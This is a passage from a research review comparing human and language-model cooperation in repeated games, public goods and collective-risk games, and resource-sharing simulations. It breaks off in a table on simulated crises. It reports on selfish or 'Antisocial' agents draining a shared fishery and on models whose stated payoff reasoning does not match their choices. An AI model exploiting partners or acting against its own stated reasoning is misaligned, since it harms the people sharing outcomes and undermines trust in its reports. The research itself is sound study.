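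A mechanism that relies on such scores is open to abuse. A player that could make itself look similar and then defect would get 3 points against every model that cooperated because of the score, and those models would get nothing.

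## Repeated encounters: retaliation, forgiveness and the last round

Two selfish players can keep cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if both play the grim strategy, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for good. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this pair of strategies is an equilibrium when the chance of another round, δ, is at least one half.

That threshold applies when each player is certain of the other's strategy. Suppose the other player is equally likely to be grim or to defect every time. If we multiply all totals by 1 − δ to simplify them, a grim player earns 3 against another grim player and δ against a constant defector. A constant defector earns 5 − 4δ against a grim player and 1 against another constant defector. The grim strategy therefore has the higher average only when δ is above 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium,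 but a player this unsure of the other's strategy earns more on average by defecting every time.

### Working back from a known end

When the players know which round is the last, backward induction undoes this cooperation. Suppose Ann and Bob play exactly ten rounds. If both cooperate throughout, each gets 30 points. If Ann plans to cooperate to the end, Bob can get 32 by defecting in round ten. If Ann expects this and defects in round ten too, each gets 28, and Bob can get 30 by defecting from round nine. A player always gains 2 points by starting to defect one round before the other, so the same reasoning continues until both defect from the start and get 10 points each.

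This reasoning requires each player to expect the other to follow it all the way. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) shows that doubt about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can make cooperation rational even when both players know which round is the last. Suppose Bob thinks that Ann plays the grim strategy with probability p and otherwise defects every time. Over ten rounds, the grim strategy earns him 30p + 9(1 − p) points on average, and constant defection earns 14p + 10(1 − p). The grim strategy is better if p is above 1/17, or about 6%. In a four-round game, p has to be above 20%. Bob can do better still by playing the grim strategy for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, so nine rounds of cooperation do not prove goodwill.

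### How people play repeated games

People cooperate more when another round is more likely. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder pooled 161 laboratory sessions in which 2,612 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that ended at random. People cooperated in 10.5% of their choices when the chance of another round was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. They cooperated in 18.6% when it was an equilibrium but too risky for someone who thought the other player was equally likely to defect always or to cooperate until someone defected and then defect in every later round. The rate was 53.6% when the chance of another round was high enough that cooperation was an equilibrium and not too risky for such a person.

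What happened in the previous round matters even more.

| Previous round | People who cooperated next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 96.6% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 33.2% |
| Only the player cooperated | 30.6% |
| Both defected | 5.2% |
| None (first round) | 47.1% |

People also learn from one partner how to treat the next. In one example from the learning model that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder fitted to these sessions, a person has a 43% chance of cooperating in the first round of the first game. The chance of cooperating at the start of the next game rises to 66% after five rounds of mutual cooperation, but falls to 31% after one round of exploiting a partner and four of mutual defection. Two people with the same habits can therefore look like a cooperator and a defector because they met different partners. A language model usually starts each game with no such history.

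Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) removed doubt about the partner's strategy by pairing people with robots that they knew to be grim. People still cooperated more in the first round when another round was more likely. But some defected and later returned to cooperation, even though a grim robot never cooperates again after a defection.

People cooperate less when they know which round is the last, even if the game is as long on average. In a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, people cooperated 27% of the time when each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another, so that games averaged two rounds. They cooperated 10% of the time when they knew there would be exactly two.

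With experience, people move slowly towards the result of backward induction. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which most students played 30 games with changing partners. In the eight-round game with the weaker incentive to defect, as students gained experience, cooperation fell in the last round but rose to almost 90% in the first. Students learned to cooperate until a certain round and then stop. Once they had learned this, the round in which they stopped gradually moved earlier.

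People seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because they have more to gain from it, and not, as many researchers had assumed, because they can't think through so many steps. Embrey and colleagues compared an eight-round game with a four-round game whose payoffs made cooperation equally attractive. First-round cooperation was about the same in both, mostly between 40% and 60%.

Some people never learn to defect first, or choose not to. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Over about the first week, the first defection shifted to earlier rounds, and then its timing stabilized. Roughly 40% of the players avoided defecting first, even after hundreds of games.

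People cooperate more when they keep the same partner than when their partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses human data from an earlier experiment with 100 rounds, in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. When partners change, someone who defects is unlikely to face retaliation from the person they defected against.

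### Early comparisons of models with people

Most direct comparisons with people used models that newer ones have replaced, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other early models play ten-round games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, one opponent was a script that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. Changing the labels, the order of the options and the cover story made little difference.

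GPT-4 scored higher by refusing to forgive, because the scripted player never retaliated. It earned 90 points, whereas cooperating in every round would have earned it 72. But when it played a copy of itself, it cooperated in all ten rounds.

GPT-4's inflexibility lost more points in the Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to match but prefer different options. People often solve this game by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote a script that alternated between the options. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it scored more from, so it matched the script only half the time. A match gave 10 points to the player who preferred that option and 7 to the other. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 got 50 points and the script got 35. Taking turns would have given each 85. GPT-4 coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's choice before making its own.

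*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| What players knew about the end | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10.3 | 16.2 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| 0% chance of another round | 9.2 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
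| Exactly 2 rounds | 10.1 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% chance of another round | 27.4 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21.4 | 24.0 | 30.5 | 1.6 |
| 75% chance of another round | 37.6 | 37.8 | 98.7 | 0.8 |

The first two rows describe the same game, and people treated them alike. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 37.5% of cases under one description and in 100% under the other. Mentioning a possible next round may have been enough to make it cooperate. In the last row, the models' average almost equals the human rate, but one model nearly always cooperated while others rarely did.

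The same paper compares how people and models adapt to an opponent's habits. In a 50-round game of rock-paper-scissors, a scripted opponent usually repeated its move after losing, so a player who had just won could usually win again by repeating theirs. People finished about 25 points ahead of this script on average, while the models finished about 16 points behind. The models beat a second script by about 15 points, compared with 6 for people. The models made similar moves against both scripts, which suggests that their usual habits happened to suit the second script but not the first.

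*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) examines what happens when an opponent changes strategy midway, but its results are too unreliable to support firm conclusions. It reports that a model needed 3.7 rounds to recover from the switch and people needed 5.4, yet according to its introduction, models adapted more slowly. Only ten people were tested. According to the conclusion, people cooperated more in the long run, but the results table shows cooperation rates of 62% for people and 67% for the model. If the payoffs in that table are averages per round, they are also higher than the game's rules allow at those cooperation rates.

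Gao and Raffo compared five small open models with the people who had fixed or changing partners. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in all 100 rounds of both conditions. Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with supposedly changing ones, and Falcon cooperated more than 87% of the time in both conditions. Phi cooperated more when its partners supposedly changed (50%, up from 28% with a fixed partner), whereas people cooperated less. Gao and Raffo cite *Nicer Than Humans* as finding that some larger models also cooperate more than people.

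These differences from people are large, but each model played only one run of 100 rounds in each condition. The changing partners were also partly fictional, because the prompt announced a new opponent but the model faced a player with no memory. The results show that these models responded to the announcement differently from how people respond to real strangers, but not how the models would treat a series of different players.

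### Twenty-five models in 38 games

The broadest study of repeated play is Affonso's, from April 2026. He tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and collected 826,990 choices. The prompts described the payoffs in words, labelled the actions with neutral letters in random order, and listed all earlier rounds. They also gave the number of rounds, which was ten in most games. Sixteen models, most of them small, played against each other, copies of themselves and scripted players. Nine larger models played only against scripted players, playing each game once against each script.

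The models differed little in games of coordination, bidding and strategic reasoning. For example, they matched their partner's choice in 62% to 85% of rounds in coordination games. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These rates are averages over ten games, although Affonso's main figure presents them as rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Four of the games are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three are public goods games, and the others include a game about whether to visit a crowded bar. He compares the averages with a human rate of 37%, but the comparison is rough because the human rate comes from one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

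Affonso also reports that cooperation fell from one generation of models to the next at OpenAI and rose at Google, though these trends depend on model size.

| Type of model | Cooperation rate, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
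| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

The trends are clear among the small models, but the latest change among the larger ones goes the other way at both companies. Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI, a 33-fold fall in cooperation, also compares a Mini model with a Nano model. Cooperation fell eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Affonso also says that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini, but the defection rate rose only from about 50% to 94% between the two models.

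Some models' cooperation rates differ partly because they faced different opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time, compared with 71.5% for Opus 4.6. But Haiku's partners cooperated in only half of the rounds it could respond to, while Opus's scripted partners cooperated in 72%. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round, instead of 37%. This estimate is rough because some of the scripts copy the other player's moves and would have defected after Haiku did.

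### Three ways to end a game

The models differed as much in their last-round behaviour as in their overall cooperation. The last two columns of the table show how often a model cooperated right after its partner cooperated or defected. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
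| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, as often as in round nine. This rate partly reflects its opponents, because several of the scripted ones defect often and Opus rarely cooperated after a defection. If Opus responded to cooperation and defection at its usual rates, it would reach 57% when about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Against opponents who had always cooperated, it may have cooperated in nearly every last round.

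Affonso suggests that Opus treats cooperation as valuable in itself, and its written reasoning in the last round does mention fairness and mutual benefit. He also says it may not have applied backward induction. He contrasts its last-round cooperation rate of 57% with a human rate of 10% to 20%, citing Embrey and colleagues among others. Embrey and colleagues describe last-round cooperation in most of the earlier experiments as close to zero or soon reaching low levels. The rates for Opus and for people are also not directly comparable, because Opus played against scripts, while people play against other people who expect the game to end.

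Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in just over half of its games in round nine and in none of its 61 games in round ten. GPT-4.1 did almost the same. Both models took the first step of backward induction and stopped there, which is the best reply to some of the scripts, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects gets 32 points, while one who defects from the start gets 14. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection would therefore serve its own interest poorly against this opponent.

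*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) reports much more cooperation. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B in every pairing, including self-play, and told them that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, except that GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games.

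The two studies' results differ most clearly for Llama 3.3 70B. Affonso found that it cooperated only 20% of the time, and more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%). He used more kinds of games and included opponents that defected early, whereas nobody defected before the last round in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. Their main prompt also called the cooperative action L every time, listed it first, and asked for a single letter without an explanation. A preference for the first option could have raised the cooperation rate in their study.

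A preference for one letter can't fully explain the models' choices, because they switched letters when the instructions changed. When the instructions included the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Pal and colleagues also varied the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. Like people, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less in some situations when the game was more likely to end. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama did not change their behavior.

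### How one stray defection can lock in a pair

A single mistake can produce many rounds of mutual defection. Suppose Ann plays tit-for-tat and Bob plays grim trigger. They cooperate for two rounds, and then Ann defects by accident, perhaps because the program couldn't read her reply and recorded it as a defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
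| Ann | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Bob | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

Ann goes back to cooperating in round four, but Bob defects to punish her. She copies his defection in round five, and neither of them cooperates again. Each finishes with 17 points instead of 30. They defect in 70% of their choices, although 13 of the 14 defections are responses to one accident.

The effect of an accidental defection depends on how the players respond. In the next table, both players follow the same rule, and Ann again defects by accident in round three. A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats a choice that earned 5 or 3 points and changes one that earned 1 or 0.

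| Rule | After the accident | Rounds of mutual defection | Ann's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | both defect for good | 7 | 18 | 13 |
| Tit-for-tat | they take turns defecting | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | both defect once, then cooperate | 1 | 30 | 25 |

Pal and colleagues looked for such rules by asking each model 50 times what it would do after each possible result of a round. GPT-4o played a grim strategy, cooperating only after mutual cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after being exploited, a strategy Pal and colleagues call "Forgiver". But if one of two copies following this strategy defected by accident, the two would take turns defecting until the game ended, as two tit-for-tat players would.

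People can also get stuck in mutual defection. At the average rates that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report, and if players choose independently, a one-sided defection leads to mutual defection in the next round 46% of the time, and mutual defection continues into the following round 90% of the time. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after only 0.3% of its partners' defections, while DeepSeek R1 did so after 22.8%. On the same assumption, mutual defection would continue 99.4% of the time between two players with Gemini 3 Flash's rate and 60% of the time between two with DeepSeek R1's.

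When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. People also become more forgiving when told this.

Whether forgiveness is worthwhile depends partly on how many rounds remain. Suppose Ann and Bob are stuck in mutual defection, and Bob thinks there is a probability q that Ann plays tit-for-tat and would follow him back to cooperation, and that otherwise she will keep defecting. He has to cooperate twice to find out, because Ann can't respond to his first attempt until the next round. Compared with continuing to defect, he loses 2 points if she keeps defecting. If she follows him, he loses 1 point at first and then gains 2 in each remaining round. With five rounds left after the first attempt, trying is worthwhile if q is above 18%. With one round left, q must be above 67%, so a player who refuses to forgive near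 a known end may be doing so only because too few rounds remain.

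## Groups that share a pool or a resource

When Bob defects in a two-player game, Ann knows who did it and can respond by defecting against him alone. If they belong to a group of six that shares one pool, her only response may be to hold back her own contribution, which also hurts the four players who did nothing wrong. If the players see only the group's total, she can't tell who gave too little.

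In a group, one player's choice can also matter much less, or much more. Suppose a group needs a fixed total to avoid a disaster. One player's contribution makes no difference if the others give far too little or already give enough. But if the others fall just short, a single missing contribution can ruin the result for everyone.

### How people's contributions decline

A player in a public goods game earns the most by keeping all their money, but people usually contribute part of it. *Aging and wisdom* cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies, in which 711 groups contributed 37.7% of their money on average. This is a share of money, so it can't be compared directly with the similar 37% cooperation rate that researchers often quote for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a share of choices.

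Contributions usually fall when people repeat the game. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, people who saw their own earnings after each round cut their contributions from 49% to 18% over nine rounds. People who saw only what others had contributed cut theirs from 47% to 29%.

*The stability of conditional cooperation* describes two early explanations for such declines. One is that people are mostly self-interested but take time to learn that they earn more by keeping the money. The other is that people will give if others do, and give less as others disappoint them. The faster decline among people who saw their earnings supports the first explanation. But the other group cut its contributions too, so learning from one's own earnings probably doesn't explain all of the decline.

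The average also doesn't show that some people keep giving. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* reanalyses data in which the average contribution fell from 6.53 to 1.07 tokens over 27 rounds. At least half of the participants gave nothing in each round from the third on, but 21% still gave something in the last round.

Punishment can reverse the decline in contributions. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, contributions rose over 40 rounds when people could pay to punish each other. When they could only express disapproval in public, contributions rose for a while and then fell. By contrast, the language models that could punish each other in a public goods game ended up contributing slightly less.

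Cooperation also declines outside the laboratory. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. Each group shared a loan, and if it did not repay in full, every member lost access to future credit. The researchers attribute much of the long-term decline to departures from rational behaviour, so falling cooperation does not necessarily mean that people are learning to be selfish.

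### A shared target and a shared risk

In the collective-risk game, a group tries to reach a target. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it holds less, they lose all their remaining units with probability p. Players never get their contributions back. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

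Let X be the amount in the pool at the end. A group that reaches the target keeps 240 − X units, which is highest when X is 120 and each player keeps 20. A group that misses the target keeps (1 − p)(240 − X) on average, which is highest when X is 0 and each player keeps an average of 40(1 − p). Contributing nothing is therefore best for the group when p is below one half, because 40(1 − p) is then more than 20. When p is above one half, meeting the target exactly is best.

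| Risk (p) | Nobody gives anything | Everyone gives 20 | Everyone gives 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 20 | 22 |
| 10% | 36 | 20 | 19.8 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| 90% | 4 | 20 | 2.2 |

The table gives each player's average payoff. Falling just short is especially costly when the risk is high, because the players lose their contributions and probably their savings too.

When the risk is low, contributing can produce a mutually destructive outcome. If the risk is 10% and everyone gives an equal share, each player ends with 20 units, but they would have averaged 36 by giving nothing. A researcher who scored every contribution as cooperation would record this as a success.

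It is an equilibrium at every risk level for everyone to contribute nothing, since one player can add at most 40 units and can't reach the target alone. When the risk p is one half or more, there are other equilibria in which the group collects exactly 120. If a player in one of these gave nothing instead, the group would miss the target and that player would keep 40(1 − p) on average, so no one contributes more than 40p in equilibrium. At a risk of 50%, only an equal split of 20 units each meets this condition. At 90%, one player could contribute as much as 36. The high-risk game therefore resembles a Stag Hunt, in which players may hold back because they doubt the others.

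The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 to study climate change. In their experiment, groups of people reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. The low-risk groups could expect to keep more money by not aiming for the target, although anything they contributed before missing it was wasted. Players also had a reason to contribute that the payoffs leave out, because a successful group's money paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, as *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* explains.

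Human groups do better when they can share their mood and expectations, according to *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*. The messages helped willing contributors keep going after the group had fallen behind, but did not change committed free-riders.

### Five models that hardly respond to the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) reported 3,950 collective-risk games with five language models. In 550 of these, six copies of one model played each other at eleven risk levels from 0% to 100%.

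| Model | Units given at 0% risk | At 10% | At 90% | Target reached when there was a risk | Attainable payoff lost, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 100% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 77% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |
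| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | | 0% |

Four of the models gave about the same amount at every risk level above zero. Grok's contributions varied more but did not rise steadily with the risk. Human groups never reached the target at 10% risk and reached it half the time at 90%, whereas Claude and Gemini reached it every time at both risk levels.

A very cautious player might prefer 20 units for certain to a 90% chance of 40, so contributing at 10% risk isn't necessarily a mistake. But caution can't explain contributions at zero risk, where a player who gives 20 units loses them and helps nobody. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still gave nearly 20 units or more at zero risk.

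Models with the same success rate wasted very different amounts. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but a Gemini player kept 20 units on average and a Grok player only 5. Grok's groups had usually reached the 120-unit target by about the seventh round, and each player then put in another 13 units on average.

Qwen's players, by contrast, gave 2 units in 99% of their decisions in the first nine rounds, and then 95% of them gave nothing in the tenth. Most groups had 108 units before the last round and failed, although every group would have succeeded if its players had repeated their previous contribution. At 90% risk, the players ended with an average of about 2 units each, less than the 4 they would have averaged by never contributing.

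A higher success rate can go with lower earnings. The standard prompt describes the target as "an average of 2 per player per round". When Huynh and colleagues removed this hint and a similar one, Qwen's success rate rose from 0% to 100%, but its average payoff fell from 10.8 units to 5.2. Its players gave about 35 units each, which probably left them slightly better off at 90% risk but much worse off at 10% and 50%.

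### What the models were told to want

The standard prompt calls the pool a "climate account" and says that the group "must" reach the target, but it never states the player's goal, so a model may have taken reaching the target as its task. Huynh and colleagues first replaced the loaded words with neutral ones, and most models still contributed when the risk was zero. They then added a sentence saying that only the player's "own final cash payoff" mattered.

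| Units given | Neutral wording, 0% risk | Selfish goal, 0% risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The selfish goal nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's contributions at zero risk, but both models still gave a full share at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Its groups missed the target in every game at 10% risk, which left members with an average of about 29 units each instead of 20.

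The models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly. Huynh and colleagues also asked whether a player earns more on average by giving 2 each round and reaching the target or by giving nothing and missing it. At 10% risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna said in 97% of their answers in the first and fifth rounds that giving nothing earns more. The same models gave an average of 20.1 units in those games and 20.3 at 90% risk. A very cautious player could answer this way and still contribute, but these models' correct answers about payoffs were a poor predictor of how they played.

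### When one player stops paying

In another 1,000 games, one model joined five scripted players. The group can't reach the target if the scripted players always give nothing, and it reaches the target without the model if they always give 4. The model should contribute nothing in either case, though it may need a few rounds to work out what its partners are doing. After the outcome was settled, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 1 unit or less, while Qwen gave 8 to 12 and Grok gave 11 to 16. Arithmetic errors may explain some of these contributions, because the prompt lists every past contribution but not the total.

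Only 186 of the 1,000 games contained the best possible play, which in every case was the equal share that most of the models tend to give anyway.

One player can make a whole group miss the target. Groups of six Gemini players always reached it, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. When a group entered the last round needing exactly an equal share from every player, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time, while Gemini almost always gave something. If the risk is 90% and Qwen withholds the final 2 units, its average payoff falls from 20 units to 2.2, and everyone else's falls from 20 to 2.

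Groups made up mostly of Claude or Grok players could cover Qwen's missing contribution because they had already contributed more than they needed to. One Grok player was also enough to rescue five Qwen players in most games. Contributing a little extra therefore helps protect a group against unreliable partners, though Grok contributed far more than this required. Other models took advantage of Grok's extra contributions, with GPT-5.6 Luna giving only 10.5 units on average when it played with five Groks.

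### Which models spread

Skipping the payment lowers Qwen's payoff by 17.8 units in that example, but Qwen still earns 0.2 more than its partners. In general, whoever gives less in a group has a higher average payoff than the others, unless disaster is certain after a missed target. This matters if people choose the models that earn the most.

Huynh and colleagues simulated such a process, in which agents tend to copy others that earn more. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen spread most. At 90% risk, the models the process favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, Gemini spread most at 50% and 90% risk, partly because agents could now copy players from more successful groups. At 10% risk, Qwen was favoured in both populations. The winners changed when the pressure to copy was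 weak or when the researchers left out one of the candidate models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models would spread in a real market.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied group size while keeping the population at 512. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies, using words such as "altruistic" for half of them and "selfish" for the rest. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a program that could play without further calls to the model. Simulated users copied the combinations of model and attitude that earned more.

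| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Altruistic users, groups of 4 | Altruistic users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare here runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest. Altruism survives better in small groups partly because some of them, by chance, contain only altruistic strategies and earn a lot. In the public goods game, a contributor also gets back half of each point contributed in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64.

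The 23% in the collective-risk game is what near-total defection would produce, even though it is higher than the 4% in the public goods game. Each player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 point per round, and everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes. A group of 64 does best with exactly 32 contributors, when it earns 160 points in total. It does worst with 31, when it earns 33, because 31 players give up their point and the group still misses the threshold. If nobody contributes, the total is 64, which is (64 − 33)/(160 − 33), or 24%, on the scale.

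Asking for altruism did not guarantee a good result either. In groups of 64 that shared a resource, Gemini's altruistic strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare, even with no selfish strategies present.

### Resources that can run out

A shared resource adds another danger, since taking too much now leaves less for everyone later. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river, use the same mathematics.

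The survival rate is the share of runs that last 12 months. Efficiency is the total catch divided by 600 tons, the amount a group gets by taking 50 tons from a full lake every month. The two measures can rank groups in opposite orders. A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons, for an efficiency of 17%, while a group whose agents each take 1 ton a month keeps the lake full all year but catches only 60 tons, for an efficiency of 10%.

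In the 2024 results, GPT-4o did best, with survival in 8 of 15 runs and an efficiency of 55%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never got through the year, and their runs usually collapsed in the first or second month. These early collapses are weak evidence of greed. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to models not working out the long-term effects of their catches, and survival times improved when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

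A single greedy agent can still do a lot of harm. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents, the number of runs that survived fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the average catch per agent also fell by almost half.

*Social Priors* (2026) found a much clearer effect. All five groups of its reference model lasted the year. When a model from the paper's "Antisocial" training condition replaced one of the five agents, none of the 15 groups lasted the year, and they survived 3.7 months on average. A group counted as surviving may still end with an empty lake, because the paper requires more than 5 tons of fish before the last catch but sets no minimum after it.

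Agents can also waste a resource because they fail to coordinate. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without letting the agents talk. When they prompted each agent to predict what the others would do, the total gain was 207. When they prompted agents to work out a division of the task from their roles and the situation, the total was 400. The payoffs were the same under both prompts, so the lower total does not show that the agents were more selfish.

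Newer models do better in GovSim's fishery, though the rules of the latest test are slightly different. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in five runs each. Every agent needed 7 tons a month and dropped out for good if its catch and savings could not cover this. With a lake of 100 tons, the fishery lasted all 12 months with at least one agent left in 72.5% of runs, but all the agents avoided starvation in only 52.5%, a difference that researchers would miss if they measured only the state of the lake.

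Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75%, although this could be chance given the number of comparisons. When the lake's capacity gradually fell to 65 tons, five agents could survive only by saving early, and just 5% of runs avoided starvation, with or without laws.

In the harshest version, capacity fell to 56 tons. The lake could then supply 28 tons a month, enough for four agents but not five. A collapse here should count as a failure to cooperate only if the group could have avoided it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) checks for this by first calculating whether any pattern of use could sustain the resource.

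The one way Rehm's agents could reduce demand was to vote a member out. Across all three versions, they often proposed this but passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the member who would go. The fishery often collapsed because they refused, but the collapse was not mutually destructive compared with a removal, because the removed member would have been worse off than in the collapse.

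## Attack and escalation in simulated crises

An attack in a simulated war often ends the game, so players can't retaliate or forgive in the next round, as they can after a defection in most repeated games. Researchers therefore measure the share of games that end in war, how many players attacked and how long peace lasted. If players can choose among many levels of force, researchers also record the highest level anyone reached. One attacker is enough to start a war, so the war rate is different from the rate of mutual defection.

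### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin gave language models two actions, "attack" and "do nothing". The agents chose at the same time in each period, and the game ended as soon as any agent attacked. The prompt ranked the outcomes in the same order as the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't give them points. From best to worst, the outcomes were attacking while the other agent did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other agent attacked.

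Chupilkin used ranked payoffs to avoid arbitrary numbers, but the prompt doesn't specify whether payoffs add up over time. If they do, ten peaceful periods could be worth more than one successful attack, but if only the final outcome counts, a long peace is worth no more than a short one. A model that attacked immediately may simply have assumed the latter.

Four models each played 20 games of each of four versions, 320 in total. The basic version had two agents who did not know how long the game would last. The other versions added a third agent, announced that there would be exactly ten periods, or let the agents send public messages. The table shows the share of games that ended in war.

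| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
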